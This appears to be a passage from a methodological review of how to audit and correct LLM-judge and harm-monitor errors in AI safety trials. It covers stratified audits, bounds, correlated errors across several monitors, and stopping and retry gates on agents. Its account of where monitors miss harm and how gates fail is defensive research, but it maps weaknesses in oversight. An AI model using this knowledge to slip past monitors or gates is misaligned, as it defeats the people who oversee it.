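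### An example with fifteen labels per condition

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a software package that applies these corrections to small evaluations. When there are few labels, the package pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable target. One demonstration, using synthetic data for which the true answer is known, shows how an audit can change the conclusion.

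In the demonstration, a student has built a tool that gives written feedback on practice job interviews. The student adds style rules to the tool's prompt to make the feedback plainer, runs 60 practice sessions through both versions and has a language-model judge score the feedback out of 25. The plainer feedback is truly 1.5 points better, but it is also shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. Arawjo set this bias to almost exactly cancel the improvement. The judge's scores show a difference of −0.08 points for the plainer version (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the student would conclude that the rules made no difference.

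The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version, without knowing which version produced them. The judge's scores agree closely with these labels, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between numerical ratings) of 0.83. Yet the corrected estimate puts the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works even though the student never suspects that the judge's scores are biased towards long answers.

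High agreement could not reveal the bias because agreement mostly reflects how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones, while the comparison depends on a small shift between the two versions. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, tests on raw judge scores falsely showed a difference most often when agreement was high. For yes/no ratings, higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw ratings still falsely showed a difference about 37% of the time.

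Fifteen labels per arm would be far too few for a rare harm. The demonstration instead used a score that varied in every output, and both versions responded to the same sessions. In the running example, random audits of 15 conversations per arm would find no harmful conversation in either arm 64% of the time. Arawjo treats 15 as a minimum and recommends at least 30, but even audits of 30 per arm would find none 40% of the time.

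Arawjo also gives a rule of thumb for when to use a judge. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is 0.4, each label is worth about 1.5 labels, and if it is below 0.2, the judge is not worth using. By this rule, the monitor in the running example would add little in the control arm, where its squared correlation is 0.27, and should be dropped in the treated arm, where it is 0.16. But the rule assumes that the company picks conversations for review without looking at the monitor's readings, and the monitor is much more useful for choosing which conversations to review.

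### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

Instead of drawing one random sample from the arm, the company can draw one from the flagged conversations and another from the unflagged ones. It then estimates

*ĥ* = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*,

where *p* and *q* are now the shares of harmful conversations that reviewers find in the two samples. This is the formula for imputing harm from an auxiliary sample, but *p* and *q* come from the arm itself, so nobody has to assume outcome stability.

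The audit can work even if the monitor is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. The confidence figures can be badly wrong and still be useful, as long as they separate answers that are right more often from those that are right less often.

Suppose that a share *g* of the audits goes to flagged conversations. In a large arm, the variance per audited case is then

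*r*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*g* + (1 − *r*)² × *q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *g*).

Harmful flagged conversations make up a share *rp* = *sh* of the arm, and harmless flagged ones a share *r*(1 − *p*) = *f*(1 − *h*). Substituting these, and the matching shares for unflagged conversations, gives

*h*(1 − *h*) × [*sf*/*g* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)/(1 − *g*)].

The factor outside the brackets is the variance with labels only, so the bracketed term is the fraction of that variance that remains. The next table gives the result for the control arm.

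| Share of audits on flagged conversations | Variance per audited case | Change from labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (their share of the arm) | 0.0143 | −27% |
| 26% | 0.0069 | −65% |
| 50% | 0.0085 | −56% |
| 75% | 0.0158 | −19% |
| 90% | 0.0385 | +97% |

Neyman allocation gives the best share. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains that this rule assigns more labels to groups whose outcomes vary more. Each group's share of the audits is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its harm labels. Flagged conversations are few, but their harm labels vary more because about a third are harmful. Unflagged conversations are nearly all harmless, but there are 21 times as many. For yes/no flags, the rule splits the audits between flagged and unflagged conversations in the ratio √(*sf*) to √((1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)), which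 is 26 to 74 in the running example.

The base rate does not appear in this ratio, so the same split is best in both arms of the running example. It removes 65% of the variance in each arm and cuts the number of audits needed to detect the effect from 2,300 per arm with random labels to about 870. The company can work out the split from the error rates in an auxiliary sample. If those error rates don't hold in the trial, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased.

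Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each use of automatic scores contributes. They took datasets that people had fully labelled, hid the labels and revealed only those each method requested. In their main tests, which covered preferences between two answers and whether evidence supported an answer, each method could request a quarter of the labels. After they divided the items into ten groups by score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, the best correction of the type described above reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

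Liu and colleagues therefore recommend proportional sampling within score groups as a starting point. That advice suits common outcomes better than rare harms. In the running example, proportional sampling removes 27% of the variance, the same as the best tuning weight, while the best split removes 65%. But they also found that unequal sampling increased the error when outcomes varied among cases with confident scores. Similarly, a company running a safety trial almost doubles the variance if it trusts the monitor's clean verdicts and sends 90% of its audits to flagged conversations.

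### Missed harms

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harm that the monitor missed. In the control arm, 40 of 9,546 unflagged conversations are harmful, or about 4 in 1,000. With the best split, an audit of 870 conversations covers 226 flagged and 644 unflagged ones. Reviewers would find about 80 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and, on average, 2.7 among the unflagged ones. Each missed harm they find counts as about 15 in the estimate, so one more or one fewer moves the arm's estimated harm rate by 0.15 percentage points. Unflagged conversations account for 74% of the variance, even though they also receive 74% of the audits.

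Reviewing only flagged conversations can distort the comparison between arms, because the monitor may miss more harm in one arm than in the other. In the trial of the safeguard that makes harm subtler, both arms contain 200 harmful conversations per 10,000. Reviewers who checked every flag would confirm 160 of them in the control arm and 80 in the treated arm, and would conclude that the safeguard had halved harm. They would not see the other 40 in the control arm and 120 in the treated arm, because the monitor did not flag them.

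Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar problem in real data. Farahat used a language model to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings, then estimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs. About 95% of the postings that the model called remote were remote according to their text, so the classifier would have looked excellent in the usual check of flagged records. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. The missed postings also paid more than the ones it caught, because they tended to be long and mention remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Removing the model's misses, with the employers' markings treated as the truth, eliminated the bias, but removing its false positives did not.

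In Farahat's study, the model labels the cause (remote work) rather than the outcome (pay). A monitor in a safety trial labels the outcome, so misses affect the estimate differently. But in both settings, reviewing unflagged cases is the only way to learn how many cases the classifier misses and what kind.

An audit may also find no missed harm by chance. With 644 unflagged conversations per arm, this would happen about 7% of the time in the control arm and 26% of the time in the treated arm. The standard formula would then estimate zero variance from unflagged conversations, making the confidence interval much too narrow. Farahat uses the "rule of three" for the same problem when planning a second round of audits from a small first round. If reviewers find no cases among *n*, the true share could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 644 conversations this is 0.47%, slightly more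 than the true share in the control arm. A company can use this upper value to plan the audit, but should report the result with an interval designed for small counts.

### Reweighting enriched samples

An audit that deliberately includes many flagged conversations has a far higher proportion of harmful ones than the trial as a whole. The next table shows the estimates the company would get if it treated the 870 audited conversations in each arm as a random sample.

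| | Control | Treated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found, on average | 82 | 49 | |
| Raw share of audited conversations | 9.5% | 5.7% | −3.8 |
| Reweighted estimate | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 |

To reweight the sample, the company divides each audited conversation by the probability that the audit would include it. Dell and Rambachan give the general formula. With a tuning weight added, it is

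*ĥ* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*wRᵢ* + (*Aᵢ*/*πᵢ*) × (*Yᵢ* − *wRᵢ*)],

where the sum covers all *N* conversations, *Aᵢ* is 1 for an audited conversation and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is its audit probability. In the control arm, a flagged conversation has a probability of 226/454 and counts as 2 conversations, while an unflagged one has a probability of 644/9,546 and counts as 15. Leaving out the probabilities is even worse in prediction-powered inference than in a simple count. The enriched sample contains so many false alarms that the full correction would subtract 16.5 points from a flag rate of 4.54% and put the harm rate at −12%.

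Reweighting works only if every conversation has some chance of being audited. Researchers who study rare topics often label only texts that contain certain keywords, but Dell and Rambachan advise against this if the results are meant to cover all texts. For example, an audit limited to conversations that mention "overdose" would not show how the monitor handles the others. Dell and Rambachan suggest giving a higher chance to cases that are hard to classify, such as those on which several models disagree, while still giving every other case some chance. Another option is to set each text's chance by how close its embedding is to that of a short description of the harm.

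The company can put all conversations that users complained about in a separate group and audit every one, as long as it records complaints in the same way for the whole arm. Adding a few notorious cases to a random sample instead would bias the estimate, because the company didn't select those cases with a known probability.

### A protocol for the audit

The following protocol combines the guidance from Arawjo and Farahat with the points above.

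1. **Fix the reference standard.** Write the rule for what counts as harm, including borderline cases, before anyone reviews trial conversations. Decide what happens if a transcript does not contain enough information. Farahat leaves such cases undetermined and calculates the result under two different assumptions about them.
2. **Freeze the monitor.** Record its exact version, prompt and threshold. Use separate data for any tuning. If someone adjusts the prompt after looking at the audited cases, the monitor will do better on those cases than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.
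3. **Set the audit probabilities.** Choose them separately for flagged and unflagged conversations, use the same rule in both arms, and let a computer draw the sample. Store each conversation's probability. Reviewers must not replace a conversation because it is long or unpleasant.
4. **Blind the reviewers.** Hide the arm, the reading and the sampling group, and mix all the conversations together so that their order does not reveal the flags.
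5. **Preregister the analysis.** Name the estimator, the rule for choosing *w*, the type of confidence interval and the way of handling undetermined cases. Calculate the interval by user if the trial assigned users.
6. **Report the monitor and the audit.** Give the number of conversations and audits in each group, the agreement between reviewers, and the agreement between the monitor and the reviewers in each arm. Report the raw difference in flags alongside the corrected effect.

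Some audits begin with a small pilot and use its results to choose which conversations to audit next. Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records. A pilot can improve the split of the audit sample, but because its labels influence which other conversations are audited, reusing them in the final estimate can bias that estimate. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot with the second round, one such method improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A company with a usable auxiliary sample can avoid the problem by using that sample to set the split before the trial starts.

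### Cost and very rare harms

At ten minutes per conversation and one reviewer each, auditing 870 conversations per arm takes about 290 hours, compared with about 770 hours for a purely random audit. Even if the trial had unlimited conversations, the company would have to audit about 820 per arm, because unaudited conversations make the flag rate more precise but do not show how many flags are wrong or how many harms the monitor missed. Farahat calls the limit that the audit's size puts on precision the "audit floor".

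A better monitor saves more. The next table shows how much of the labels-only variance the best split removes for different monitors.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Best share for flagged conversations | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 26% | 65% |
| 80% | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| 95% | 3% | 43% | 85% |
| 95% | 10% | 59% | 73% |
| 72% | 43% | 58% | 9% |

Reducing false alarms was the best way to improve this monitor for a trial that relies on flags alone, but reducing misses helps more in an audited trial. Reviewers can quickly identify false alarms among the flagged conversations, but they have to search for misses among thousands of harmless ones. A company could therefore lower the monitor's threshold for the audit. A monitor that catches 95% of harm and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations is more useful here than one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%.

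The last row shows the judge from the clinical trajectory audit. It barely reduces the number of labels needed, but it does no damage either. Reviewers would have to audit about 2,100 conversations per arm, while a trial that used only that judge's flags would need 460,000.

Scores can help locate the harmful conversations that the monitor misses. Suppose that 15% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones score just below the threshold. Sampling these borderline conversations as a third group raises the variance removed from 65% to 76%. Splitting the flagged conversations into high and medium scores instead raises it only to 68%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines such groups with prediction-powered inference, but its theory requires a fixed number of groups, so a company should not keep adding groups as the audit grows.

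For very rare harms, even an efficient audit needs many labels. If a safeguard halves a harm that affects 0.15% of conversations, detecting the change requires labeling about 31,000 randomly chosen conversations per arm. With the running example's monitor and the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged conversations, it takes about 11,100 per arm, or 3,700 hours of review across both arms. The trial would also need almost 100,000 conversations per arm to supply enough flagged ones.

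A smaller audit can still show whether the monitor misses far more harm than expected. At a harm rate of 0.15%, reviewers who read 644 unflagged conversations would find no missed harm about 82% of the time. If they found none, they could rule out a rate of missed harm above about 0.45% of all conversations. That limit is three times the total rate of harm, so the audit could not show whether the safeguard had halved the harm.

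## Bounds and repeated monitors when labels are missing

A company may be unable to review any of the trial's conversations, and it may doubt that error rates from another sample apply exactly to the trial. It may still be confident that the monitor's sensitivity is between 60% and 90% and its false positive rate is between 2% and 4%. Partial identification uses such limits to calculate a range containing every effect compatible with the limits and the data. The company can also run several monitors and infer their error rates from how often they agree, but this requires assumptions about how their mistakes are related.

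### From limits on errors to limits on the effect

Researchers find the range of possible effects by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with every permitted combination of error rates and discarding combinations that imply a negative harm rate. If both arms of the running example share the same sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the effect is −0.0077 / (*s* − *f*). Since *s* − *f* ranges from 0.56 to 0.88, the effect lies between about −1.4 and −0.9 points. The company therefore doesn't need to know either error rate precisely to conclude that the safeguard reduces harm.

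The range is much wider if the error rates may differ between the arms. If the monitor had a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2% in the control arm, the harm rate there would be 4.4%. If its false positive rate in the treated arm were 3.77%, every flag there would be a false alarm and the harm rate would be zero, so the effect could be as low as −4.4 points. At the other extreme, harm could be 3.05% in the treated arm and 0.63% in the control arm, an increase of 2.4 points.

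| What both arms share | Lowest effect (points) | Highest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| False positive rate only | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| Sensitivity only | −4.4 | +2.1 |
| Neither | −4.4 | +2.4 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from letting the false positive rate differ between arms. A company with some evidence about that difference can get much narrower bounds than those in the last two rows. If the arms share the same sensitivity and their false positive rates differ by at most half a point, the effect lies between −2.2 and −0.3 points.

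Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without some numerical limit, any flag rate is compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 100%, because the monitor might flag harmful and harmless cases equally often. Assuming it flags harmful cases at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, since the two rates could still be equal. A method that gave valid 95% intervals under such weak assumptions would have to return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

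Their own bounds on an arm's harm rate *h* use only its flag rate *r*, a minimum sensitivity *s*ₘᵢₙ and a maximum false positive rate *f*ₘₐₓ:

(*r* − *f*ₘₐₓ) / (1 − *f*ₘₐₓ) ≤ *h* ≤ *r* / *s*ₘᵢₙ,

with a lower limit of zero if the left side is negative. With a minimum sensitivity of 60% and a maximum false positive rate of 4%, the running example's effect could be anywhere from −7.6 to +5.7 points. The earlier range was narrower mainly because it also assumed a false positive rate of at least 2%. Flags that must be false alarms cannot be harm, so it helps to know that a monitor is no better than a certain level.

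Chen and colleagues tried these bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 caught 79.5% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the others. Using these rates as the limits put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding two less accurate models did not narrow this range. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated error rates widened it to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

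These ranges also leave out chance variation in the flags. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) finds the same omission in much of the literature. With 10,000 conversations per arm, a 95% interval for the difference in flag rates runs from −1.32 to −0.22 points. Dividing the lower end by 0.56 and the upper end by 0.88 gives a range for shared errors of −2.4 to −0.2 points, compared with −1.4 to −0.9 when chance variation is left out. A larger trial would remove this extra width, but it would not narrow the original range.

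A company might prefer to set one limit on the monitor's overall error rate. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) uses a limit on misclassification to bound treatment effects in studies that compare changes over time between groups. When the harm is rare, a limit on total error does little to narrow the range of possible effects. The running example's monitor misclassifies just over 3% of conversations in each arm. If the company knew only that this figure was at most 3.5%, the effect could be anywhere from −7.8 to +6.2 percentage points.

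Bounds can also reflect uncertainty about what counts as harm. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) calculates the range of results across all defensible classifications of ambiguous texts, without assigning probabilities to them. Suppose reviewers agree on the harmful conversations in the running example, but find another 0.5% of conversations in each arm that experts could reasonably label either way. The effect then lies between −1.5 and −0.5 points. A more precise definition of harm could narrow this range, but collecting more labels would not.

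### Breakdown values

A breakdown value shows how far an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. In the running example, the conclusion is that the safeguard reduces harm. Suppose that the control arm's error rates are known to be 80% and 3%, so its harm rate is 2%. The benefit disappears if the treated arm's harm rate is also 2%, which requires its sensitivity *s*₁ and false positive rate *f*₁ to satisfy

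0.02 × *s*₁ + 0.98 × *f*₁ = 0.0377.

If the false positive rate *f*₁ stays at 3%, a fall in sensitivity *s*₁ from 80% to about 41% would eliminate the benefit. If *s*₁ stays at 80%, a fall in *f*₁ from 3% to about 2.2% would be enough. Smaller changes in both could also eliminate it. For example, a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2.6% would do so, although both are within the company's original limits.

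The breakdown value for the false positive rate hardly depends on the control arm's exact error rates. For any values within the original limits, the benefit disappears when the treated arm's false positive rate is about 0.8 points lower than the control arm's, provided that sensitivity is the same in both arms. The breakdown value for sensitivity varies more with those rates. If the control arm's sensitivity were 60% and both arms had a false positive rate of 2%, the benefit would disappear if sensitivity were 18 points lower in the treated arm, instead of 39.

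Whether a fall of 0.8 points is plausible depends on the intervention. A safeguard that makes the assistant hedge could easily remove a quarter of the false alarms, as the medical prompting study suggests. Dell and Rambachan recommend reporting results this way, for example by stating how much worse than on benchmarks the models would have to perform to overturn a conclusion. Readers can then judge whether such a change is likely, even if they disagree about the monitor's exact error rates.

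### How three monitors can replace labels

*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) argues that experimenters should spend part of their budget on measuring the same hidden outcome in several ways. For yes/no outcomes, three measurements can be enough to estimate the harm rate without any labels. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that among harmful cases, and separately among harmless ones, knowing one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the others'. Each monitor must also be more likely to flag a harmful case than a harmless one.

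Three monitors are needed for the data to provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the harm rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates. Two monitors provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

The harm rate can be calculated as follows. Let *Cⱼₖ* be the covariance between the flags of monitors *j* and *k*, and let *T* be the average product of all three flags after subtracting each monitor's flag rate. If *dⱼ* is monitor *j*'s sensitivity minus its false positive rate, conditional independence implies

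*Cⱼₖ* = *h*(1 − *h*) × *dⱼdₖ* and *T* = *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − 2*h*) × *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃.

The unknown *d*s cancel in the ratio

*T*² / (*C*₁₂*C*₁₃*C*₂₃) = (1 − 2*h*)² / [*h*(1 − *h*)].

Suppose the company runs three independent monitors, each with the error rates of the running example. In the control arm, every covariance is 0.0116 and *T* is 0.0086. The ratio is 47, which gives a harm rate of 2%. (A rate of 98% would give the same ratio but a negative *T*.) The next table shows the pattern behind this result, per 10,000 control conversations.

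| Monitors that flag | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 102 | 0.3 |
| Two | 77 | 26 |
| One | 19 | 830 |
| None | 2 | 8,944 |

If three monitors make independent errors, they almost never all raise a false alarm on the same case, so a unanimous flag nearly always indicates harm. Researchers can repeat the calculation in the treated arm, so the method allows the monitors' error rates to differ between arms. If the errors were independent, three monitors would therefore solve the problem of differential error without an audit.

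The method gives wrong estimates when the monitors share mistakes. Suppose that all three monitors wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless conversations, perhaps fictional stories about crime, and that their other false alarms are independent. Each monitor still has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. The method now estimates harm at 2.9% in the control arm and 1.9% in the treated arm. The estimated effect is still almost right, because the shared mistakes are equally common in both arms. But if the safeguard doubles the shared mistakes to 2% of harmless conversations in the treated arm, the estimated harm rate is 2.9% in both arms and the estimated benefit disappears.

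Shared misses are harder to notice. If all three monitors score a tenth of harmful conversations exactly as they score harmless ones, the method counts those conversations as harmless and estimates the control arm's harm rate at 1.8%. Adding a fourth monitor that makes the same mistake would not change the estimate.

### How correlated the errors are

There is strong evidence that language models' errors are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

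Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions and not from anything the models have in common. Errors that coincide are a problem for a company that relies on independence, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using the best available monitors may therefore make the independence assumption less realistic.

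The 42% figure cannot be applied directly to yes/no monitors, because two such monitors that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people.

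The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones is approximately

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation],

which is 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

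Some reference labels in this study were debatable because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so nine models that agree against a narrow human majority are not necessarily wrong. However, the number of effective votes was similar on a task where the panel was right 89% of the time and on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

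Asking one model the same question in different words is even less likely to give independent verdicts. Using human labels as the truth, Dell and Rambachan measured how far the verdicts from pairs of prompts departed from independence on the US bills mentioned earlier and on speeches about immigration. When both prompts went to the same model, the departures were 3 to 6 times the 5% significance threshold for the bills and 8 to 20 times the threshold for the speeches.

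### Methods that weaken the independence assumption

One response is to explain the shared errors with observed features of the text. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) assumes only that the monitors' errors are independent among cases with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, language or an embedding of the text. Error rates may vary with these features, which in a trial can include the arm. If the shared false alarms in the example all came from fiction, and the researchers recorded which conversations were fictional, accounting for that feature could remove the problem.

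Once the method has estimated each monitor's error rates from the pattern of agreement, it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to single verdicts:

*Mⱼ* = (*Rⱼ* − *fⱼ*) / (*sⱼ* − *fⱼ*).

With the running example's error rates, a flag counts as 1.26 and the absence of a flag as −0.04. These values average exactly 1 for harmful conversations and 0 for harmless ones. For three monitors, the method replaces the missing harm label with

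*M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃.

This has the same averages, which stay correct even if one monitor's error rates are wrong, as long as the other two monitors' rates are right and the independence assumption holds.

In a simulation of political advertisements with three independent labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% when researchers treated the majority vote as the truth. The simulation guaranteed that the independence assumption held. A more realistic test without that guarantee used 1,412 complaints about Chinese officials and three language-model labels to estimate the relationship between an accusation of wrongdoing and whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors.

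| Labels used | Estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all complaints (benchmark) | −1.04 | |
| One model's labels, treated as true | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three models' labels, corrected | −0.84 | 86% |
| Model labels and 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The correction was a large improvement on using a single model, but its intervals missed the benchmark nearly three times as often as they should have. Egami and Shin advise using at least three groups of models, with models from one family treated as a single group within which errors may be related in any way. This test had only two groups, because two of its three models were versions of GPT-4. Egami and Shin suggest that human annotators could form another group, even if they are not fully accurate, because people may make different mistakes from language models.

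With four or more monitors, researchers can partly test the independence assumption. Four monitors provide 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so the fitted model can fail to reproduce the data. Given enough conversations, the test could detect the shared false alarms in the earlier example, because the monitors unanimously flag those conversations more often than they flag harmful ones. It could not detect harmful conversations that no monitor can distinguish from harmless ones. Researchers can use any available audit labels to correct the remaining errors without assuming independence.

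Other methods model the dependence or set limits on it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes the links between judges in its statistical model, so agreement between judges with the same weaknesses counts for less. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows how to identify the effect on an unobserved outcome from several proxies, but needs nine assumptions. *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (2012) calculates the tightest possible bounds on the effect when unmeasured factors link the outcome to its proxies.

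With three monitors, a limit on how often all three raise a false alarm together gives a simple lower bound on the share of harmful conversations. In the example with shared mistakes, all three flag 2.0% of control conversations. If the company assumes that at most 1% of harmless conversations are falsely flagged by all three, at least 1.0% of control conversations must be harmful. Chen and colleagues derive bounds of this kind without assuming independence, and Dell and Rambachan suggest using benchmarks to decide how much dependence to allow. But existing benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions and programming tasks, so setting the limits for a harm monitor would still require some judgement.

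### When the log leaves out what matters

Some uncertainty comes from what a company chose to store. In the toxicity example, Chen and colleagues also calculated the bounds for a log that recorded how many models flagged each response but not which ones. The range widened from 49.7–70.7% to 34.8–73.1%, because a flag from GPT-4 is better evidence than a flag from the weaker Claude 2. Another 28,194 responses had only counts, and the upper bound for them was 100%.

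Missing information about timing can be just as damaging when an AI agent takes many steps. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company can learn about a new safety rule from logs of an agent that ran without it. A monitor scores every command the agent proposes, and the rule, a "stopping gate", would end the run at the first score above a threshold. The existing logs serve as the control arm, and the researchers try to infer what would have happened in a treated arm with the gate.

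Suppose an agent takes four steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would stop the run before the third step. If the harm happened at the second step, the gate would be too late, but if it happened at the fourth, the gate would prevent it. We cannot tell which happened from a log that records only that the run was harmful. If 100 of 1,000 runs were harmful and the gate would have stopped 60 of those, between 40 and 100 would still be harmful with the gate. Logging more runs in the same way would not narrow this range.

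Recording harm at each step solves the problem. Using 300 runs in a command-line test environment, Zhao and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that at most 6.4% of runs would be harmful under a stopping gate. Without the timing of harm, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%. Replaying the logs predicted a harm rate of 3.9%, and live runs with the gate produced 3.0%. The company also has to state what it assumes happens after a stop, because logs recorded without the gate contain no stops. The study assumed no further harm, which might be wrong if stopping left a system half updated.

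"Retry gates" create a different gap. They refuse a risky command but let the agent continue, so its later actions follow a refusal that is not in the log. Timing information cannot fill this gap, so Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the test environment before every high-scoring step. They later restored these states, had the gate refuse the command and let the agent continue. They did this only for runs that the gate would have interrupted, and fixed their predictions before looking at the results of live runs.

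| | Retry gate 1 | Retry gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the gate would interrupt | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, predicted with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Harm rate if each refusal counts as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |

Without any gate, 34.5% of runs were harmful. The log alone was not enough to determine whether gate 2 would reduce or increase harm, but the reruns correctly predicted a large reduction. A rule fixed in advance required a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%, and the reruns led to the right decision on both gates. Treating each refusal as the end of the run would have led to approving gate 1, which failed the rule in live runs. Once the log had been collected, the reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as full live tests of both gates, and half as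 many as a smaller live test that the researchers designed afterwards.

The predictions were slightly too low in all four settings where the researchers tested retry gates, so the restored runs may not have been perfectly realistic. If restoring a state changes the probability of harm by at most two percentage points, the resulting error in the prediction for gate 2 is at most 0.02 × 41% = 0.8 points. Unlike many safety trials, the study used a fixed program to check each command against a written policy. An error-prone monitor's mistakes would have added to the uncertainty about the gate.

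Replay works only if the change does not affect the agent's earlier behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 live runs were aborted, significantly more than predicted from the logs. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so every run would have had to start again from the first step. A shared workspace caused a similar problem. When one agent continued another's work, testing the second agent from a clean start gave a harm rate of 17.8%, compared with 11.5% in live runs. Starting it from the workspace the first agent left gave about 12%.
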